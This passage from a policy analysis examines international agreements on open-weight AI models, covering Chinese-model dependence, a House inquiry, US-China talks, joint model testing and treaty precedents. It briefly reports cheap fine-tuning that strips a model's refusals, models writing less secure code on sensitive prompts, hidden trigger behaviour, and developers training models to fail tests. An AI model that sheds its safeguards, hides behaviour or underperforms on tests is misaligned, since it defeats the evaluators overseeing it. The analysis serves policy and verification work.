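OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many inference providers, gives some idea of this hidden use. Lambert and Brand report that Chinese models' share of the open-model tokens it handled rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. Qwen led in downloads, largely because of its small models, but DeepSeek led on OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter data because the service has few users and its figures over-represent models that are hard to get elsewhere. The data are useful for checking download figures but are a poor measure of the whole market.

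| Source | What it measures | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of models created August 2024–August 2025 | 17.1% (about 40% where a country is known) |
| Lambert and Brand | All downloads of about 1,500 leading language models to March 2026 | 56% |
| Lambert and Brand | New derived models, February 2026 | 70% |
| Lambert and Brand | Tokens from leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% |
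| Dunivin | 2026 papers using one model family, with no observed link to China | 9.2% |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be averaged. They show that Chinese weights are very important to people who build on open models, but less important to AI users as a whole, many of whom use closed models. They can't be used to rank countries by dependence. To do that, a negotiator would need to ask companies and ministries which models they run and how long it would take to replace them.

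### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) asked three companies those questions in an inquiry that began in April. Their Republican chairs published the results on 20 November. The United States leads in closed models and chips, yet many of its companies build on Chinese weights.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the companies told the committees. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, but this became public only after an outside developer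 recognised the model.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures would miss their use of the models, and neither company has a payment it could threaten to withhold. This may change as developers start to charge. Moonshot's licence for K3 already requires some large companies to negotiate terms, and The Next Web reports that Alibaba wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models. The chairs present such charges as the point at which users become dependent on a technology that is no longer cheap. But charging would also give American buyers some market power, because Chinese developers would then have revenue to lose.

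The chairs compare Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove. The comparison works best for tracing, because companies can rename a model and build it into other products, making it harder to find than a radio on a tower. It works less well for replacement. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. One company's estimate isn't strong evidence, and DoorDash had reason to play down the problem, but six months is much less than the years it took to remove Huawei equipment.

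Their recommendations include an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the federal ban would have a narrow waiver process.

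The bill of materials is the most useful of these for an agreement, because a government can't judge its own exposure without knowing what its suppliers run. The federal ban would use market power mostly over American companies. Anysphere, for example, might have to rebuild Composer 2 on another base to keep it in federal work. Moonshot would have no new reason to test its models more carefully, because passing a test wouldn't lift the ban.

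The ban would also do little about misuse, because criminals don't need a federal contract to modify a model. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairs cite an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The report's best example of exposure to misuse comes from South Korea, where attackers breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports that the chairs cite, the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea has its own developers and could have banned every Chinese model from its banks, but that would not have prevented the breaches.

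In July, nearly 200 American start-ups had already asked the government for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to Constantin's *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026). They said a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. In their letter, quoted in ITHome's *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026), they call a ban a "tax on intelligence" and argue that it would weaken American start-ups, leave foreign rivals with the models and fail to stop the models from spreading.

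The start-ups have an obvious interest in free models, but they are right that an American ban wouldn't stop the spread. That is a good objection to a general ban, but a weaker one to the chairs' narrower proposals, which mainly aim to keep Chinese models out of certain systems. How much a restriction would hurt start-ups also depends on the alternatives. The chairs found that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Eleven days after their report, Amazon published Ergo, which narrowed that gap. If Ergo is also cheap to run, the start-ups would lose much less from a restriction than they would have in July.

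For a negotiator, American dependence on Chinese models doesn't change the United States' rank much, since the country was already near the top. But it makes an American threat to exclude all Chinese models less credible, because exclusion would also hurt American companies.

### Whether free models create dependence

Countries with few chips have more at stake. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that they can't train leading models, whatever they spend on education or regulation. Without open weights, their ministries would have to run weak models or send their data to a foreign provider. Gomes accepts that running models is getting much cheaper, but argues that a country using a cheap foreign service still depends on the service's owner. With open weights, it can adapt a small model to its own languages and laws and keep its data in the country.

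Such a country also has a claim to help write the rules. Governments with plenty of chips may consider the loss of an open model minor, because their companies can buy or build another. Gomes proposes an institution similar in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they don't divert material to weapons. By analogy, countries could accept controls on the most dangerous models in return for reliable access to the rest. Negotiators could propose this exchange in a new body or an existing one, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative.

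The bargain may restrict less than it appears to. In Lambert and Brand's data, about three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. An agreement that held back only frontier models would leave nearly all of these available for now. Countries with little compute therefore have more reason to seek a say in where the threshold lies, and how it changes as small models become more capable, than to insist on a seat for every technical decision.

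Several American organisations worry that free models create dependence on their supplier. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese systems gives Beijing leverage and brings security flaws and official ideology into foreign systems. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use helps developers improve their models, and better models attract more users. According to the House chairs, researchers at a Chinese state academy have described China's approach similarly, saying that cheap exports attract foreign users and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" then makes it hard for them to leave.

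Beijing can't switch off a model that a ministry has already downloaded, so it would have less leverage than the word "dependence" suggests. It could withhold the next version, though, which would hurt more each year as the old one aged. Singapore, for instance, would need a new base for its national model. Hidden flaws are a more immediate risk. Bot Mutiny reports that the chairs cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Users who have the weights can test for such behaviour, but a small ministry may not have anyone who knows how.

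The recent history of derived models also counts against strong lock-in. Lambert and Brand found that European models, mainly Mistral's, accounted for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% two years later. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Developers largely moved away from two favourites in quick succession. A ministry with an approved system and trained staff could probably switch too, though more slowly.

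Open weights reduce a country's dependence if it would otherwise rent a closed foreign service. This is probably the much more common case among countries with few chips. But if a country would otherwise pay a local developer, free foreign models may put that developer out of business and increase the country's dependence, which is a real concern for France or South Korea.

### Non-state groups and weak defences

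Many of the people most likely to misuse open weights don't answer to any government, which limits what agreements between governments can do. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on 17 November, examines the growing risk that open-source AI will spread to malicious non-state groups, and why policy hasn't kept pace. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) had announced a project to map how such groups could get AI capabilities and then judge how well existing non-proliferation and arms control frameworks would work against them.

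Those frameworks mostly rely on states to control materials and equipment, and published weights offer little to inspect. Governments can still protect likely targets and control the other things an attacker needs. A January 2026 article by Chan, O'Hanlon and colleagues, as summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's site, supports this approach. The article warns that risks grow when AI capabilities coincide with weak oversight or access to materials, and recommends wider cooperation, especially to help regions with limited regulatory capacity.

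Weak cyber and biological defences call for different priorities. Poor computer security in a country's hospitals mostly harms that country, although attackers can use its machines to reach others, whereas a failure to detect an outbreak or control dangerous biological materials puts people everywhere at risk. Biological defence is therefore closer to a weakest-link good, meaning one where everyone's safety depends on the least protected country, and rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for it wherever it is worst. Help with cyber defence depends more on generosity, or on what the recipient can offer in return.

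Assistance and restraint also work better together. In the earlier example, the full agreement delays a dangerous capability from month 3 to month 24. Suppose country D needs until month 36 to secure its hospitals alone, but only until month 20 with foreign help. With neither the agreement nor the help, its hospitals are vulnerable to the capability for 33 months. Help alone reduces this to 17 months, and the agreement alone to 12. With both, D secures its hospitals four months before the capability arrives.

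Countries like D therefore deserve high priority for assistance, even though their signing an agreement would not lengthen the delay. Özcan and colleagues similarly list investment in resilience among governments' tasks. Assistance could include early access to defensive tools, engineers to install software fixes, and laboratories that can identify a new disease. It can begin before there is an agreement with Beijing or Washington.

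If exposed countries got only assistance, powerful governments would still decide alone which harms matter. The talks would also lose useful knowledge, since the people who run a country's hospitals know best which systems are too old to fix. But most of these countries have too few specialists to follow long technical talks, so they would gain little from being invited. A reasonable compromise is to rank countries for assistance by how much harm it would prevent, and to invite a few of them to help choose the harms that testers look for.

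South Korea would be a good choice for the second role. It is rich and technically skilled, so it needs less assistance than most countries. Its banks were also recently attacked, reportedly with an open-weight model. The banks' records of how the attacker got in could help testers decide which tasks the next model should have to fail before anyone publishes it.

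## Willingness to cooperate and the groups that already exist

However much a country could do for an agreement, it adds nothing if it refuses to join or breaks its word. Its willingness is the chance that it joins, gets its companies to comply, and keeps the commitment in a way that other members can check. A government may sign and then lose in court, which is a real possibility in the United States. It may control its companies well but quietly exempt one. Or it may comply fully but in secret, so other members can't tell and have less reason to keep their own promises.

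### What an approach is worth

The expected value of approaching a country is pΔ − c, where Δ is the country's marginal contribution, p is its willingness and c is the cost of the attempt, in the same units as Δ. The cost includes diplomats' time, whatever they concede to get a hearing, and the progress they could have made elsewhere. Here is an invented example with two countries, in which p is the product of the three chances that make up willingness:

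| | Δ | Joins | Binds its companies | Keeps it checkably | p | c | pΔ − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 12 months | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 month | 1.4 months |
| Country Y | 3 months | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.2 months | 2.0 months |

Y is the better country to approach first, even though X could add four times as much delay. If a new inspection method raised the chance that X would keep its commitment in a way others can check from 0.5 to 0.8, the value of approaching X would double to 2.8 months, and X would come first. Work on inspection can therefore change a ranking even if what governments want stays the same.

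Unreliable promises do more damage when an agreement needs several countries at once. The full agreement in the earlier example gains 21 months of delay, of which 3 need only A's restraint, 6 need A's and B's, and 12 need all three countries'. If each country has a 0.7 chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the expected delay is 3(0.7) + 6(0.7²) + 12(0.7³), or 9.2 months. Raising A's chance to 0.9 would add 2.6 months, while the same increase would add 2.0 months for B and 1.2 for C. Securing the promise of whichever country could publish first therefore matters most.

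Governments watch one another, so their choices won't be independent. If all three countries either kept their promises or broke them together, with the same 0.7 chance of keeping them, the expected delay would be 14.7 months. This supports making each country's duties conditional on the others' compliance, although one breach would then end the whole agreement.

### What a signature proves

Nobody can measure these chances for real countries. The best evidence is what governments have already signed and done, but signatures are often weak evidence because signing requires so little of a government.

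Delaying a leading domestic model after a failed test would be much stronger evidence that a government is willing to hold back a dangerous model than signing a vague declaration. Suppose a negotiator thinks there is a 30% chance that a government is willing. If 95% of willing governments would sign the declaration, but so would 85% of unwilling ones, a signature should raise the estimate only to about 32%. If half of willing governments would delay the model, but only 5% of unwilling ones would, a delay should raise it to about 81%. No government appears to have delayed an open-weight model in this way yet.

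### The American and Chinese dialogue

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but produced nothing in writing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September they agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House described the same two measures but called the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers.

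A near miss may have encouraged American officials to propose an alert system to China. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and American forces had begun an operation to board it when a senior analyst rejected the assessment. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before American officials made the proposal. Neither government has linked the proposal to the incident.

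The agreement commits both sides to talk, but it contains no public rule on open weights or anything else developers do. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it also isn't clear which incidents would qualify for the incident channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Wang Zhiyuan adds that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat, and that China doesn't want the United States alone to define the term.

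China's commerce ministry counts a meeting during the September trade talks as the first session of the US-China dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments said the next session would be in November. On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing models.

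Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His reported remarks include nothing about sharing tests or about limits on open weights. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

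Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. The leaders discussed AI in November, but the officials may not have held their dialogue. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

There is fairly good evidence that the American and Chinese governments will keep talking. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and Chinese officials still came to New York twelve days later. The summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments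 need to talk regularly. This does not show that either government would restrain its own companies. Abiri observes that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### APEC, the World AI Cooperation Organization and the Paris Call

On 23 July, ministers from the 21 economies of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) signed a joint statement backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance" and calling for respect for security, data protection and intellectual property, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The United States and China both signed, a day after the White House accused Moonshot of copying Claude.

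APEC also includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so its members make most of the world's advanced chips and host many of them. Britain, India and the EU countries are not members, so the group leaves out France, where Mistral is based. The larger problem is that a government could sign the statement without ever intending to test anything. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thinks the phrase "strong security assurance" gives hesitant governments a way to accept open models while insisting on tests, and it probably does. The statement is good evidence that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to ban open models, but it gives almost no reason to think either would delay one.

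The World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, has 29 founding members. Xi has called for more open source and sharing, so members probably expect help in getting models more than limits on releasing them. A government that has joined would probably consider a jointly built public model under Chinese leadership. Membership is poor evidence that a government would limit releases, because most countries have no advanced open model to hold back, and promising never to publish one would require no sacrifice. China is the important exception, and it might accept duties in an organisation it founded that it would refuse if Washington proposed them. The United States is very unlikely to join because it opposes global AI governance.

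France and Canada were among six countries that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that signatories agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when to test. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

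The companies' signatures are useful for an incident system, since a developer usually learns of a problem before its government does. They matter less for open weights, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, and the Chinese companies that publish theirs would be bound only if they or their government joined.

### The network of government testers

The international network of AI safety institutes provides a different kind of evidence of willingness to cooperate, because its members do joint work. Its founding members in 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Participation is voluntary, and the network can't block a model's release. China, which publishes most of the leading open models, was not a founding member.

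When the US Commerce Department announced the network's launch, it also described a first joint test, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes evaluated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Because the model was open-weight, all three could run the same file. The British and American institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that joint testing continued despite a change of American president and considerable friction over AI policy. This makes the network's members, above all Britain, good candidates for writing common tests. However, a government that will pay testers may still refuse to restrain a national champion, and the institutes' work has not required any government to do so.

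### What rivals can learn from published weights

Loke and Casper (2026), writing in The Wire China after the May summit, argue that open-weight models suit cooperation between the United States and China unusually well, and the network's Llama test illustrates their argument. In their view, both governments value open models and fear their misuse. A serious incident would bring a public backlash in both countries, which would hurt the developers that each wants to support. Both countries have also started testing such models. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to look harder for security flaws, and a government-affiliated think tank evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. American testers have examined DeepSeek's models.

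The most original part of the argument is that published weights reduce the need for trust, because researchers anywhere can test the model themselves. To assess a closed model, a foreign government must rely on the developer's claims or obtain special access. Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group, which could later develop shared standards for high-risk open models and perhaps agree on capabilities that neither side will release.

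Inspection can settle some questions completely and others not at all:

| Claim | What testers can learn from the weights | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| This is the model that testers approved | The files' digital fingerprints match or they don't | Very little |
| The model is below a size limit | The number of parameters | How much computing power the developer used |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Whether it shows the ability in their tests | Whether better prompting or further training would reveal it |
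| The developer did not copy another model | Whether the weights resemble those of a known open model | Distillation, which copies behaviour and leaves different weights |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | How it responds to the triggers they try | How it responds to triggers they didn't think of |
| The developer has nothing stronger | Nothing | Everything |

Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to use the ability once, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who runs the model offline can try thousands of times. Testers should therefore report how hard they tried, and both sides should agree in advance how much effort a test requires.

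The two governments also need to agree on the tests without revealing the questions in advance, because a developer that sees them can train a model to do badly on them. One solution is for each side to publish a digital fingerprint of its questions before a model's release and reveal the questions afterwards. The other side can then confirm that nobody changed the questions to suit the result. This wouldn't work for questions about biological weapons, which neither government should ever reveal.

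It is easy to detect when a government openly breaks a promise not to publish models that fail a test, because anyone can download the published model. But by then nobody can recall it, so inspection helps mainly by deterring governments that fear retaliation or embarrassment. This deterrence is incomplete, because a developer or official could leak the weights anonymously, and outsiders couldn't trace the leak by comparing the file with a model they had never seen.

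Unreleased models are the largest gap. Moonshot could give the Chinese army a stronger model than the one it publishes, and Anthropic could do the same for the Pentagon, without leaving any sign in public weights. Checking for such models would take inspections of data centres, records of large training runs or informants inside companies. Testing is also lopsided, since American testers can examine the best Chinese models but Chinese testers can't examine the best American ones. Beijing may object, although it reveals nothing extra by agreeing to tests of files its companies have already published. The argument for low-trust cooperation therefore works well for an agreement about what companies publish but poorly for one limiting how powerful their models may become.

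### The United States and China first

The case for starting with these two countries has four premises:

1. No agreement achieves much without both, because they have nearly all the leading open models and the largest hubs.
2. Each would gain something from an agreement.
3. Each could check whether the other complied.
4. Other countries would follow, or would matter little in the meantime.

There is strong evidence of their power, at least to limit releases, but their motives are less clear. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Two months later, Bessent praised the military understanding and said on the same day that keeping the technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

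That attitude rules out many agreements, but perhaps not one limited to open weights. A limit on publishing dangerous models would barely affect the leading American laboratories, since they don't publish their best models. It would hurt Chinese companies more, because they win users abroad by publishing theirs. The difficulty is therefore finding something to offer China in return. Easier access to chips is the obvious offer, but Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip controls stayed out of the September talks, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that dispute unresolved in November. Excluding chips helped the talks begin, but it may make an agreement harder to reach. Washington could instead offer to let American hubs keep hosting, and American companies keep using,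 Chinese models that pass the tests.

Loke and Casper concede that each side will be tempted to use safety standards against the other. For example, American testers could set a passing score that Chinese models don't meet. Open weights partly remedy this, because Chinese researchers can run the same test on American open models and publish the scores.

Talks could also be worth holding even if they fail. Former American officials argue that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In the formula, this reduces the cost of the attempt and might even make it negative. China would learn about the United States too, so the benefit is clearest for information that makes both countries safer, such as how a new kind of attack works.

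The United States and China can leave other countries out of their agreement only until the French company Mistral catches up with the models the two have agreed to hold back. Negotiators could use the months before then to bring in France and the EU.

### Middle powers first

Supporters of this approach would begin with countries such as Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. They argue that these governments can agree quickly and have the testers needed to write a good standard. Developers would adopt it to keep their customers, and the American and Chinese governments would eventually find it easier to accept the standard than to replace it.

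The network of institutes supports the claim about testers, and the Paris Call gives some support to the claim about speed. But only six countries signed the Call, and countries can agree on vague terms much faster than on a rule about which models a company may not publish. The claim about customers is doubtful, because a common purchasing rule wouldn't stop a developer that was content to give its model away.

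Above all, such an agreement would not affect Chinese or American releases. Its supporters can reply that a ready-made test would be valuable after a serious incident, when China and the United States might want to act within weeks, and that middle powers can test published models and warn hospitals and banks about them. These are good reasons for middle powers to build tests now, but not to postpone talks with the two countries.

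A group of middle powers might also serve as a backup if the dialogue between the United States and China collapsed, because testers in Singapore or London could go on comparing results with both sides. To do this, the group would have to avoid looking like an American alliance, which is difficult while its best-established network includes the United States but not China.

### Everyone first

Weights cross every border, so the fairest forum for writing rules about them would be one open to every state. A universal rule would also leave no obvious refuge for developers or hubs, and governments that helped write it might be more willing to enforce it. China favours this approach in principle. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, alongside the dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental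 dialogue* (2026).

The United States rejects global governance of AI. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A universal forum starting now would therefore have to work without the United States or produce a text too weak to change what anyone publishes. APEC's statement is already that weak, even though only 21 economies had to agree on it.

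China also risks little by holding its position while an American refusal is certain. Beijing could make the position more credible by letting testers chosen through the UN examine a leading Chinese model before its release, and by delaying the release if the model failed. Other governments would learn much more about China's willingness to cooperate from that than from another call for cooperation.

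A universal forum has better prospects where it doesn't need to restrain anyone. Countries without leading developers want early warnings, help with defences and access to shared models, and such a forum could organise all three. These countries could take part from the start, and their hospitals would benefit even if the United States stayed out. For limits on releases, it makes more sense to start with an agreement between the United States and China that other countries can join, and to have some of the exposed countries present while the two draft it.

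## Combining the criteria into a ranking

Different countries rank highest on different criteria. Britain has some of the best testers and Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips, but neither has a leading open model. A negotiator who wants a single list has to decide how much each strength counts. Treaty drafters face a similar problem when they decide which countries must join before a treaty takes effect.

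### Treaties that set conditions on who must join

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a fixed list, its Annex 2, have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with power or research reactors. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 listed states are not among them. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have neither signed nor ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

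*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the negotiations, shows that the reactor criterion largely disguised a narrower aim. The governments that wanted a strict condition cared about eight states: the five recognised nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. When Britain floated a formula that covered only those eight, some governments objected to giving them a veto, and others feared it would confer a special status on the last three. A longer list, which included Bangladesh and Peru, avoided singling anyone out but kept all eight vetoes.

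Negotiators had other options. Japan would have accepted any 30 ratifications and Australia any 60. The United States suggested requiring 95% of the listed states, or letting those that had ratified meet and waive the condition. China, Russia and Britain insisted that every listed state ratify. The drafters chose this strict rule, which gave India a veto, although India had already said that it would not accept a text that put its freedom to stay out in question. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* quotes India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, as saying that the country would "not now, not ever" sign while the clause stood.

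One missing ratification can also encourage another. When Russia's parliament voted to withdraw its ratification, its chairman complained that the United States had failed to ratify for 23 years, according to a statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Missing ratifications also make accusations of secret tests harder to check. According to the same collection, the United States accused China in February 2026 of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The treaty organisation's sensors had recorded two tremors on the day of the alleged test, but both were too weak for it to determine the cause. The treaty provides further ways to check such claims, but only once it is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

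The treaty has been of some use. The Korea Times reports fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. But a looser condition for entry into force would probably have served it better. Johnson points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which needed ratification by three named governments and any 40 others, and took effect within two years. China and France joined only in 1992, so a list that included them would have delayed it by two decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states. This put pressure on the United States, which stood to lose important posts in the new organisation if the convention took effect without it. The United States ratified in April 1997.

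The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals set a required share of world consumption instead of listing countries that had to ratify it. Under UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, the protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had ratified it and together represented at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. It took effect on that day. A large enough consumer could still have blocked it in practice by not ratifying.

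The Kyoto Protocol's rules for taking effect combined a minimum number of countries with a minimum share of emissions. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, at least 55 parties had to ratify it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Iceland became the 55th state in May 2002, according to the *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories*, but it took almost three more years for the protocol to take effect. With the United States out, the others needed Russia's 17% of the counted emissions to reach 55%, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect 90 days later. The emissions requirement had given Russia an effective veto that was not written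 into the rules, while the requirement for 55 parties had not affected the outcome.

A share condition would work badly for open-weight models. Suppose an agreement took effect once countries with two-thirds of the world's AI compute had joined. The United States, which has received 72% since 2022, could meet the condition alone, and no group could meet it without the United States. The agreement could take effect without China, which has about 10%, even though Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. A fixed list of countries could soon omit an important one. A list of the countries behind the three best open-weight models would have named only China at the end of April 2026, but by December Amazon's Ergo had put the United States close behind.

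It therefore seems wise to name very few states, and to make only some duties depend on their joining. Governments could begin common testing once a handful had ratified, while the duty to hold back a model that fails the tests could wait until both the United States and China had joined.

### What published indexes measure

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) divides most AI indexes into those that measure how far a country has developed and adopted AI and those that measure how it governs AI. Neither kind measures what an agreement would lose if a particular country were left out.

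The development indexes can produce odd results for this purpose. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) gives equal weight to six dimensions, including utilities, connectivity, and AI and compute. France scores 88.8, the United States 88.7 and Norway 88.5. Ranking them as near equals may be fair for a company choosing where to invest, but Norway has no leading open model or large hub, so an agreement on releases would lose almost nothing without it.

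Governance indexes reward institutions and laws. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) has five equally weighted dimensions and draws on 17 indicators of policy, five of civil society engagement and 15 of enabling conditions. It then deducts points for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. Its methodology, the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), states that the index records whether governance measures exist, not whether they work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is closer to the subject. Its 130 indicators are grouped under six headings, including technical evaluation, verification and early warning. It assesses how ready a country is for frontier risks, so a well-prepared country with no developers could score very well.

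Coverage is another limitation. The OECD's index of national AI capabilities (OECD, 2026) uses 28 indicators in five policy areas, but it covers only OECD members, which are mostly rich democracies. It therefore leaves out China, India, Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

The most useful scheme for comparison comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They scored 19 jurisdictions without a frontier developer from 0 to 10 on six equally weighted clusters: economic weight; defence; resources and compute; diplomacy; democracy and AI governance; and participation in international AI governance. France came first with 8.15, Britain scored 8.08, India 6.67, Singapore 6.19, Taiwan 5.07 and the Emirates 4.74. They used the scores to show that their sample spanned a wide range, not to recommend which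 countries to approach. Defence and diplomacy carry a third of the weight but have little to do with whether a country can publish a model.

Like the three groups in the Diffusion Rule, these schemes were designed for purposes other than choosing partners for cooperation on open-weight models. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) argues that an index is more valuable for revealing gaps than for ranking countries. A negotiator should use these schemes to look for such gaps, for example by checking whether a promising partner has anyone to enforce its laws.

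### Scoring eight candidates

The scores below are illustrative. A 0 means a country offers little or nothing on a criterion, 1 that it offers something others could easily replace, 2 that it offers something substantial, and 3 that an agreement would be hard to make work without it. An asterisk marks a guess where no comparable national figure was available.

| | Model capacity | Hosting | Compute | Regulatory reach | Use and exposure |
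|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3: Ergo and the best closed models | 3: Hugging Face | 3: 72% of AI compute | 2: long reach, no law on published weights | 3: many companies build on Qwen |
| China | 3: Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2: ModelScope | 2: about 10% of AI compute | 2: strong hold on its own companies | 2: huge market, mostly its own models |
| EU | 2: Mistral Large 4 | 1: Hugging Face's European storage | 2: ASML | 3: testing duties for foreign developers | 2: the single market |
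| Britain | 0: no leading open model | 0: no large hub | 1* | 2: excellent testers, few powers | 1* |
| Taiwan | 0: no leading open model | 0: no large hub | 3: TSMC | 0: guidance only | 1* |
| UAE | 1: its own 70-billion-parameter model | 0: no large hub | 2: money and growing data centres | 0: mostly advisory | 1: built K2 Think on Qwen |
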